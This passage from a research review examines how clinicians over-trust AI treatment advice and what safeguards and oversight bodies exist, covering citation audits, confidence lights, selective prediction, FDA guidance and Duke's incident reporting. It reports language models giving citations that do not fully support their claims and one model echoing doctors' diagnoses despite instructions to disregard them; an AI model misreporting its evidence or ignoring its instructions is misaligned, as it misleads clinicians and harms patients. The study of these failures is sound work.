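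Longer sentences were less likely to be fully supported. Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them than GPT-5.4 did, but it also did worse on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the researchers changed the instructions to ask for quotes covering every point of a claim, although a gap remained.

Training may narrow the gap further. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares a medical model trained only on outcomes with one also trained to cite evidence faithfully. Two physicians checked 150 cited claims from each model and judged 29.9% of the first model's claims to be unsupported, compared with 5.2% of the second's. The researchers deliberately chose a sample with many suspect claims, so these percentages don't describe the models' ordinary output.

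### A bad citation is a poor sign of bad advice

The audits suggest that a weak citation is not a very reliable warning that a recommendation is wrong. Claude Opus 5 made 414 claims without a fully supporting quote, but an AI that searched the guideline sections the model had been given found full support for 316 of them (76%). A clinician who questioned every claim with an incomplete quote would therefore mostly be questioning claims that the guideline supported. *OpenBioRQ* likewise reports no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and giving an otherwise poorly grounded answer.

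Checking sources could therefore produce something like alert fatigue. If a doctor opens five sources and finds a gap in three, but the advice turns out to be fine each time, the doctor learns to stop checking.

Across all 14 models in Zhang and colleagues' audit, the judge found that only two of 7,049 claims with exact quotes contradicted their source. Most of those claims were probably correct, so this doesn't measure how often a wrong claim would contradict its source. But it suggests that doctors who check a claim should look mainly for what the source leaves out.

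Some omissions matter more than others. Zhang and colleagues describe claims that extend a recommendation for patients with diabetes to all patients, and claims that change "should" to "must". Claims that widened the patient group were uncommon, at three to 12 per model. But the questions came straight from the guidelines, and real patients who are old, pregnant or have several diseases would give a model many more opportunities to apply a recommendation to the wrong person.

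The worst case is a wrong recommendation with a sound citation. For the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet, a guideline that recommends diuretics for fluid retention in heart failure would support the advice to give more furosemide. A doctor who opened it would find a real guideline on the right disease that agreed with the AI, and would become more confident in the wrong treatment. Only a source about the side effects of diltiazem would reveal the error, and a model that hadn't identified diltiazem as the cause would be unlikely to cite one.

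Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a claim can match a guideline exactly and still be wrong because the guideline is out of date. Citations are more useful for catching an AI that misreports its evidence, for instance by copying the wrong dose or leaving out a group of patients who shouldn't take the drug.

### What clinicians do with a source

*Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* advises physicians to prefer tools that cite their sources, such as OpenEvidence, and then to evaluate those sources. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how often clinicians check sources, and the one-fifth figure in the illustration above is only an assumption. Companies that run evidence-search tools could replace that assumption with data by publishing how often clinicians click on a reference before they act.

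In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described several ways of checking an AI's answer. Some compared it with what they already knew, reread it, asked the model further questions or relied on gut feeling. Others checked the references, which gave them a sense of security. One Dutch doctor used Perplexity, an AI search engine, because it shows its sources.

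But the doctors described judging a source's reliability and methods, which is different from finding the sentence that supports the claim. A doctor can glance at a list, recognise a respected journal and feel reassured without learning whether the article contains anything about the recommended dose. In this way, a real citation can have the same effect as the random ones in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

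Doctors who do read the passage may fill in what it leaves out. In the *MedAgent-R1* study, the two physicians and an AI judge disagreed mainly about claims that needed one extra step of medical reasoning. For example, a source might advise against a drug if eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim might be that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose change. The physicians accepted 82% of such borderline inferences, while the AI judge accepted 68%.

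The physicians may well have been right about most of them. Specialists are expected to be able to take that step, and the AI judge may have been too strict. But the source gives no guidance for values between 30 and 72, and some drugs need a lower dose well before they become unsafe. A reader who fills in the missing step from memory is no longer checking the claim against the source.

A randomised experiment can test the overall effect of citations by giving some clinicians advice with citations and others the same advice without them. Zhang and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation of this kind of feature in urological cancer treatment by Carl and colleagues (2025). Its title begins "Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models". Greater trust is welcome if the model is usually right, but it could equally mean that clinicians follow more of its errors. To show that citations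 make clinicians more critical, an experiment would need to include wrong treatment advice and count how often each group followed it. Ideally, some of the wrong advice would contradict its sources and some would appear to be supported by them, because citations may help clinicians reject the first kind but make them more likely to accept the second.

### Explanations of how the AI decided

Before language models could cite papers, developers mostly tried to make clinicians more critical by explaining how the AI worked. Software might list the blood results that had raised a patient's risk score, or colour the parts of a scan that had influenced a diagnosis. Citations instead refer to evidence outside the model.

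Hildt describes a study of three neural networks that classified brain scans by stage of Alzheimer's disease. A program called LIME marked the regions that seemed to influence each network's classifications most. All three networks were right more than 82% of the time, but LIME marked partly different regions for each. LIME builds a simpler model that imitates the network, so the regions it marks may not be the ones the network relied on. A doctor can judge whether a marked region is a plausible place to look for Alzheimer's disease, but the classification can still be wrong even if the region is plausible.

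Research on clinicians gives little reason to rely on such explanations as a safeguard. A review of 45 studies, described in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations too much. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), an experiment in which 28 clinicians looked for breast cancer with different levels of explanation, also warns of possible adverse effects. In the 2019 antidepressant experiment, clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with a list of supposed reasons, which was an early hint of the problem. Hildt considers the evidence on medical explanations scarce in general, so concluding that they never help would be too strong.

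### Watching the AI look things up

Some newer models search for evidence while they work and show the user each step, which combines an explanation with a citation. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians trusted such a model more. The researchers compared OpenAI's o3, which could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, with the same model without its tools and with the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all three, but the researchers chose o3 because some newer models hide their steps from the user.

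The models answered 315 questions from medical exams, textbooks and similar sources, each with an image and a single correct answer. Of these, 115 were about treatment. One was about treating a 24-year-old woman with a very fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. The version without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The version with tools also chose adenosine at first, then looked up whether it was safe in asthma, found a guideline warning against it and switched to verapamil, the correct answer.

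Three physicians divided the cases among themselves and didn't know which model had produced which answer. They preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of all cases and 90% of treatment cases. In 119 of the 265 cases where they preferred it, the main reason was that the model had searched for and cited literature or guidelines. In 15 of the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it, so physicians sometimes notice when a good source doesn't fit the patient.

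The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted an answer ranked first as trusted and one ranked second or third as distrusted.

| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians trusted | 49 of about 205 (23.9%) | 67 of about 245 (27.4%) |
| Right answers that physicians distrusted | 5 of about 110 (4.6%) | 37 of about 70 (52.9%) |

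Visible tool use made little difference to how much physicians trusted wrong answers. The gap between 23.9% and 27.4% could easily be chance. Almost all of the improvement was in right answers, which physicians ranked first much more often when the model had used tools. That would help in places like the Kenyan clinics, where clinicians ignored so much good advice, but it doesn't mean the physicians became more critical.

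The ranking also distorts both rows. A physician had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong, so some of the 49 "trusted" answers may just have been the least bad. When both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to rank second or lower and count as distrusted, which probably explains a good part of the 52.9%. A physician who worked alone with one tool and could reject its answer might behave quite differently.

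When ranking the answers, the physicians considered, among other things, whether they would adopt a recommendation without needing to check it extensively against the literature. A high rank therefore partly meant that the physician saw less need to check. The version with tools was right in only 35% of cases, and 49 of the 154 answers that physicians ranked first were wrong. Seeing a model consult a guideline seems to have persuaded physicians that its answer had already been checked.

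### When checking is worth the effort

Explanations have a disappointing record, which may be largely because checking takes effort and clinicians have limited time. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) review evidence that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and conclude that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias.

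A doctor who receives an AI recommendation can accept it, check it, or work out the treatment alone. Suppose working it out alone takes four minutes. If checking the AI's source takes one minute, a careful doctor can save three minutes by checking. If checking takes six minutes, it is slower than working alone, so a careful doctor will ignore the AI and its source, and a hurried one will accept the recommendation without opening the source.

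A citation or an explanation can help a doctor judge a recommendation only when checking it takes less effort than solving the case without it. Even then, it may not help, because accepting the recommendation without checking is easier still. Doctors need some reason to check, such as a high-risk drug or a recommendation that seems odd.

Many explanations fail this test. A coloured region on a mammogram shows the radiologist where the AI looked, but the radiologist still has to read the mammogram to know whether the AI was right. Similarly, to check whether more furosemide was the right answer for the woman with swollen feet, her doctor would have to go through her drugs and ask what else could cause the swelling, which amounts to solving the case. For the young woman with asthma, the doctor can check whether adenosine is safe in seconds by reading one sentence in a guideline.

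This is the best argument for the exact quotes that Zhang and colleagues tested. A quote beside the claim cuts the time needed to check it from several minutes to a few seconds, as long as the quote covers the whole claim. If it leaves out the start date or the patients who shouldn't take the drug, the doctor still has to search the guideline. Shorter claims would also help, since one quote can more easily cover them. A confidence signal is even quicker to read, but it gives the doctor nothing to check.

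### Why American tools show their basis

In the United States, developers also have a legal reason to show where a recommendation comes from. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, and may require a company to get clearance or approval before selling one. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's current guidance on which software is excluded is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). FDA published it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the version transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

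Software escapes the device rules only if it meets all four of the law's criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, published studies and guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
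4. Its developer intends professionals to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion gives developers of tools that recommend drugs an incentive to show the guideline behind each recommendation. An AI that reads mammograms can't qualify, however clear its explanations are, because it analyses images.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results. The software should flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. Such a warning may be more useful than another reference. If the software notes that the record contains no recent kidney test, a doctor can see where the recommendation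 might go wrong, which a link to a guideline can't show.

FDA's reasoning about time matches the argument about the effort of checking. The agency does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

The 2026 revision loosened several parts of the 2022 guidance, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain.

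| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Software counts as a device | FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Software counts as a device | FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores, such as long-term risk of heart disease |
| Account of how the software works | Disclosure that developers found very hard to provide | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant information first |
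| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth criterion |

FDA still treats software that gives a single, specific output as a device. It has only chosen not to enforce the rules in these cases, and could start enforcing them without a new law. Given how little the lists of options helped physicians in the sepsis experiment, clinicians may not lose much when a tool shows one recommendation. It is harder to settle who decides that only one option is appropriate. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Several antibiotics are often reasonable, and a developer whose model has overlooked the alternatives may sincerely believe there is only one.

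The shorter disclosures could help clinicians, since few will read a long technical description during an appointment. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome them for companies with complex or secret algorithms. But they ask whether FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly.

The guidance is not binding, and the legal test concerns what the developer intends. Developers must make it possible for clinicians to review the basis of the advice, but they generally don't have to show that clinicians do so or that reviewing it helps them catch errors. FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. It also hasn't defined which decisions count as time-critical, as Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*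 (2026). Choosing blood pressure drugs at a routine appointment presumably doesn't count, and choosing vasopressors in intensive care presumably does, but a doctor with 15 minutes per patient may not have time to review the sources in either case.

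## Do warnings, confidence signals or deciding first work better?

Warnings and confidence signals are quicker to read than alternatives and citations because they only need to show when to be careful. The best evidence is for signals that change from case to case, though it comes mainly from one trial on diagnosis. In a trial that compared showing clinicians the AI's opinion before or after they made their own decision, those who saw it first did at least as well.

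### Telling clinicians how often the AI is wrong

The wording of a warning affects how well it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether they showed an invented disease. They used a simple rule, such as mostly dark cells meaning disease, and had help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third nothing about its accuracy. Although the two figures describe the same accuracy, the warning about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions and from repeating the AI's mistakes on 25 further samples that they sorted alone.

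A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also gave some protection, but in the last of the three experiments, people with AI help still made more errors than people without it.

A clinician who knows only that a tool is right 80% of the time has the same reason to doubt every recommendation. If the clinician rejects one in five at random, then out of 100 recommendations they will, on average, reject 16 right ones and four wrong ones, and follow the other 16 wrong ones. Vague warnings have a similar weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI's answers without making them more accurate.

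Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which they call the most common approach in practice, didn't improve decisions. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on similar past cases, and this was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

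The two studies may be compatible. A reminder to check the recommendation may be enough when the mistake is easy to see, as it probably was in the tissue samples. On a hard case, the doctor also needs to know which recommendations to check. A record of the tool's results in similar cases could show, for instance, that it had been right for only 12 of the last 20 patients with kidney disease. For treatment recommendations, though, someone would first have to establish the right decision for each of those patients.

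### A traffic light for each case

Qazi's group tested a case-by-case signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, plus a percentage and a coloured light for each case.

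To set the colour, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers took the average. The trial's registration gives the rules:

- Red: the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange: the average is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: all three models are 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% would turn it orange.

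Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In Qazi's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the signals may have offset about half of such a drop. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different physicians.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't separate the effect on wrong advice from the effect on right advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, physicians scored about 15 points higher on those. But the average would be nearly the same if they gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost five on the sound ones by doubting good advice. The researchers planned to compare results by colour, which would help distinguish these possibilities. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy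 figure, although Gurney and colleagues' results suggest that the light mattered more.

#### When the AI is confidently wrong

A wrong recommendation gets a green light only if all three models are certain of it. That should be rare for planted errors, because the researchers wrote them and a model that hadn't made the mistake had a good chance of noticing it. In practice, the errors come from the models. If all three failed to connect the 87-year-old woman's swollen feet with her diltiazem, all three might rate a recommendation for more furosemide highly, and the light would be orange or even green. The trial therefore probably overstates how many of the models' own errors the light would catch.

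Clinicians respond to a confidence signal whether or not it is accurate. In a breast cancer experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low AI confidence reduced clinicians' trust in the AI and agreement with it, and made diagnosis take longer. High confidence slightly increased trust.

A poor signal can therefore do harm. Suppose clinicians follow 10 of a tool's 20 wrong recommendations when there is no signal. With a warning light, they follow only 20% of the wrong recommendations marked red, but 60% of the others, because the absence of red reassures them. If the light marks 12 of the 20 red, clinicians follow about seven wrong recommendations in total. If it marks only three, they follow nearly 11, more than with no light. With these invented numbers, the light helps only if it marks more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

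### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can hide doubtful advice, rather than mark it, and leave the decision to the clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on treatment decisions with 259 American clinicians. Each read nine cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe form of breathlessness. Its three common causes each have a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient can have any combination of the three.

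An AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. Clinicians decided the first three cases without the AI. For the other six, about half of the clinicians saw every score, including the wrong ones. The other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score. The results below cover only the causes that the AI scored wrongly.

| | No AI | Doubtful score shown | Doubtful score withheld |
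|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores and showing "the model defers to you" instead prevented the extra unnecessary treatment that wrong scores had caused, but did not reduce missed treatment. Among conditions that patients had, such as heart failure, clinicians left 41% untreated when a wrong score rated the condition as unlikely, and 42% untreated when they saw the message.

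Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the condition is absent, and that conditions with scores come to mind more easily. To see how this could lead to a missed treatment, take a patient with both pneumonia and heart failure:

1. The AI rates pneumonia as likely and COPD as unlikely, and it defers on heart failure.
2. The clinician now has a likely cause that explains the breathlessness, so there is less pressure to find another.
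3. Heart failure has no score, so the clinician gives it less thought than the two conditions that do.
4. If it comes up at all, the clinician assumes that the AI would have flagged it. That is how drug alerts work, since they appear only when the software finds a problem.
5. The clinician prescribes antibiotics and no diuretic. Nothing on the screen contradicts the plan, so there is no prompt to reconsider it.

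The mistake is in the fourth step. An uncertain prediction of heart failure doesn't rule the condition out, and the uncertainty may be a reason to look harder. The clinicians made this mistake even though they had to confirm at the start that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so one reminder was evidently not enough.

However, if clinicians were reassured because they took the AI's silence to mean "no disease", they should also have given less unnecessary treatment than they did without AI. They didn't (41% against 40%), although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real drop. Another possible explanation is that incomplete information made the cases harder, as clinicians rated them slightly more difficult when the AI deferred.

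Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, and by two points among those who had. Experience with such tools may teach clinicians what a deferral means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

The experiment also tested selective prediction under easier conditions than a hospital would provide. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong score, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect filter. Real software has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, usually from its own confidence, so it would still display wrong scores that had high confidence. Missed treatment may also be the worse error in these patients, as Jabbour and colleagues point out. The experiment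 didn't test an obvious improvement, which would be to replace the deferral message with an instruction such as "heart failure not assessed: check for it".

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, a common version hides the advice until the clinician has recorded a decision.

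In some experiments, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but people found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Those people may need the extra step most.

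The main clinical trial on whether the doctor or the AI should give an opinion first is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. For 27 of them, the AI gave its opinion first. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, using ordinary references, and then pasted them into the AI with the case. In both groups, the AI could then summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. The doctors could question it before submitting a final answer.

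Doctors averaged 75% before they saw the AI, 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 85% when they used it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, doctors who used the AI first scored about 9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%).

That result doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so any order that led doctors to follow it more would tend to raise their scores. With a less accurate tool, the same order might lower them. The researchers didn't insert errors into the AI's advice, so they couldn't measure how often each group followed wrong advice. Among the doctors who decided first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors saw the AI's advice.

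#### Influence in the other direction

Everett and colleagues also found that a doctor who answers first can influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. This sometimes happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer. A doctor's mistake may therefore come back as an apparently independent second opinion. Developers could prevent this by giving the model only the patient's details until it has produced its own list.

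#### How much protection is left

Experiments that use the strict measure of uncritical acceptance have clinicians decide before seeing the advice, so they also show how much overreliance remains with this safeguard. In Goddard's prescribing experiment, doctors still abandoned about a third of their correct decisions after seeing wrong advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found nearly the same. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where the AI was wrong, and failed to adopt the AI's correct answer in 36% of the cases where their own was wrong. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice before answering,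 so deciding first may still have prevented some errors.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer. When physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with two of 25 when they saw no support. They also accepted correct advice more often when they saw support for it (77% against 34%). Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the citations may not have caused all of this difference. Still, the pattern is consistent with citations making both right and wrong advice more persuasive.

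#### Commitment and time

Deciding first could also make clinicians reject more good advice, because people may defend an answer once they have recorded it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. This pattern is sensible if confident people are usually right, but it could lead a clinician to reject correct advice when an unfamiliar illness looks familiar.

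The automatic version of AI Consult in Kenya worked roughly this way, since it checked the diagnosis and medicines after the clinician had entered them. Clinicians there disregarded a lot of good advice. There were many other reasons for that, but a health system whose clinicians also disregard good advice has little reason to add another step before they see it.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors spent 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people under time pressure were faster when they saw the advice first, and about as accurate. For a prescription, typing a drug and dose before the advice appears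 might take only a few seconds. Deciding first seems most worthwhile for high-risk drugs, where a serious mistake matters much more than a minute's delay.

### Training as the only safeguard

Both of Qazi's trials are evidence against relying on training alone. In the first, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour training course. In the second, every physician had at least ten hours of training, and those who also saw the confidence signals did better than those who didn't. Neither trial had an untrained group, so how much the training helped is unknown.

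A course on AI, like a statement of overall accuracy, doesn't tell a doctor which recommendations are wrong. A doctor who has learned that language models invent facts may still not know that a particular recommendation contains one. Knowing the usual kinds of error helps, but the doctor must still suspect the recommendation enough to check it.

Clinicians may learn when to rely on an AI more from practice than from instruction. Participants in Gurney and colleagues' study made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better, so the researchers suggested that people learn this through exposure to the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. These findings favour courses in which clinicians work through cases, including some with wrong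 advice, and find out immediately whether the advice was right. But participants in the nurse-dominant pilot got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. A hospital would also have to repeat some of the training whenever it changed models, because a new model makes different mistakes.

### How the safeguards compare

No trial has compared all of these safeguards with one another. The evidence comes from separate studies with different tasks and error rates, and much of it concerns diagnosis.

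| Safeguard | Effect on following wrong advice | Effect on rejecting right advice | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing alternatives | No clear reduction; bad options on a list attract some physicians | Unclear; may fall if all the options are good | More to read | Moderate: a randomised treatment experiment with 228 physicians |
| Citing evidence | May rise if a source seems to support the error | May fall if a source seems to support the advice | Seconds for a quote, minutes for an article | Weak: mostly associations and ratings |
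| Warning about errors | Falls somewhat | Unknown; may rise with vague warnings | Seconds | Weak for clinicians: simulated tasks |
| Confidence signal for each case | Probably falls; may rise if the AI is confidently wrong | Unknown | A glance, plus time to check doubtful cases | Moderate for diagnosis: one randomised trial with 72 physicians |
| Withholding doubtful advice | Less unnecessary treatment, but no fewer missed treatments | The filter also hides some right advice | Unknown; cases feel slightly harder | Moderate: one randomised treatment experiment with 259 clinicians and an unusually good filter |
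| Deciding first | Unclear; about a third of right answers still overturned | May rise, especially when clinicians are confident | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per diagnostic case | Weak on errors: one randomised trial of order, with none planted |
| Training | Unknown; trained physicians still follow errors | Unknown | 10 to 20 hours per clinician in the trials | Weak: no untrained comparison group |

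## Who oversees medical AI, and do they review individual decisions?

Most oversight of medical AI concerns the tools themselves, and few overseers read the individual decisions clinicians make with them. A hospital committee may spend months deciding whether to adopt a tool, but once clinicians are using it, a recommendation is usually reviewed only if somebody reports a problem. This is a poor way to find uncritical acceptance, because clinicians who don't notice that a recommendation is wrong won't report it.

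The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The law professor Nicholson Price argues that this relies too much on individual clinicians to check every recommendation, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports. None of the safeguards in the previous sections makes clinicians' checks dependable, so someone other than the clinician needs to find out how well they work.

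Hospitals, developers and regulators don't always settle who must test, monitor and correct a clinical AI system, and they don't always carry out the duties they have. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) calls this problem an "accountability vacuum", though it doesn't claim that there is no law.

### Five bodies with different jobs

Five kinds of body might seem responsible for dealing with a bad treatment recommendation, and their names are easy to confuse. In the United States, they usually divide the work as follows, though their powers vary by hospital and state.

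| Body | What it reviews | When | Power to stop a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics board | A study | Before the study starts, and often during it | Can halt the study but not routine use |
| Clinical ethics committee | A dilemma in one patient's care | When staff, the patient or the family ask | Usually none; it gives advice |
| AI oversight committee | A tool | Before launch, then at intervals | Can refuse or withdraw it, if the hospital has granted that authority |
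| Peer-review or quality committee | A clinician's case, or a pattern of harm | Mostly after a complaint or bad outcome | Can restrict the clinician and recommend changes to the tool |
| State licensing board | A clinician's licence | At application and renewal, and after complaints | Ordinarily none over a hospital's software |

A research ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB, protects people who take part in studies. If a hospital tests an AI tool in a trial, the board can demand changes or stop the trial. Buying the same tool and putting it into use usually isn't research, so the board has no role.

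Clinical ethics committees help when, for example, a family and a medical team disagree about continuing life support. They would discuss an AI recommendation only if somebody brought them the case.

Peer-review and quality committees come closest to reviewing individual treatment decisions. But they mostly review cases where a problem is already known, and they judge whether the clinician gave acceptable care. They may never learn that software suggested the treatment. Licensing boards have even less to do with the AI tools themselves, although Utah's board has been drawn into the debate over a pilot there in which AI renews prescriptions.

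A mistake in the case of the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet could get past all five. Suppose her doctor had followed the AI's advice and given her more furosemide, and she had then become dehydrated, fallen and broken a hip. A research board would have had no study to review, and an ethics committee would have had no dilemma to consider. The AI oversight committee, if the hospital had one, might have approved the tool a year earlier. A quality committee might examine the fall, but it would find a frail patient taking a diuretic for heart failure, which is common. Unless the doctor had recorded using the AI, the chart would not show that it was used.

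### Duke's checkpoints and incident reports

Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the best-documented AI oversight committees. Its programme, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, covered 52 models by 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The committee keeps a registry of tools and reviews both those Duke develops and those it buys.

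A tool passes through four phases, which the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* also used to organise its own findings:

1. Developers build the model and test it on the records of past patients.
2. The model runs silently on current patients, so its predictions can be compared with what happens, but clinicians don't see them.
3. Some clinicians use the tool, and the team measures whether it helps.
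4. The tool goes into general use, with continued monitoring.

Between phases, the committee decides whether the tool may proceed. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* likens these checkpoints to regulatory stop points for software. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists evidence that a team can submit, including a fact sheet with instructions for users and a summary of the tool's clinical value, safety, usability and fairness. The team must also document changes that might alter the tool's legal status, such as a new risk threshold or a new decision it is meant to support. Reviewers may require an approved IRB protocol before clinicians use the tool, which is one point where the work of two of the five bodies overlaps.

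The members of Duke's oversight committee are mostly experts in data, regulation and hospital operations. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists a vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer as co-chairs. It also lists the chairs of three subcommittees (regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring) and leaders from innovation and nursing, but no designated seat for an ethicist.

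After an AI tool launches, Duke reviews only some individual cases, according to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Duke added an AI flag to the system that staff already use to report patient safety events. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation. They work with two people Duke has made accountable for the tool, one for its clinical use and one for the model. The reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, the cause and what should change, including for near misses. Severe events go to the AI programme's leaders.

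This seems a sensible design, since it adds no separate form for busy staff and brings in someone who understands the tool. It will work best for mistakes that somebody catches. A pharmacist who stops a dangerous dose suggested by an AI can report it, but a doctor who accepts the dose won't if the patient has no obvious reaction. Even when the patient is harmed, whoever files the report has to know that an AI was involved, and Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that staff may not realise which of their tools use AI. Patients and relatives are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely see the AI.

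Duke also tracks the number, severity and type of reported events for each tool. Those counts have the same weakness as an override rate, because few reports may mean that a tool is safe or that its users have stopped noticing its mistakes. Joyce and colleagues don't say how many events the flag has caught, and their account isn't an independent evaluation, because Economou directs the programme they describe.

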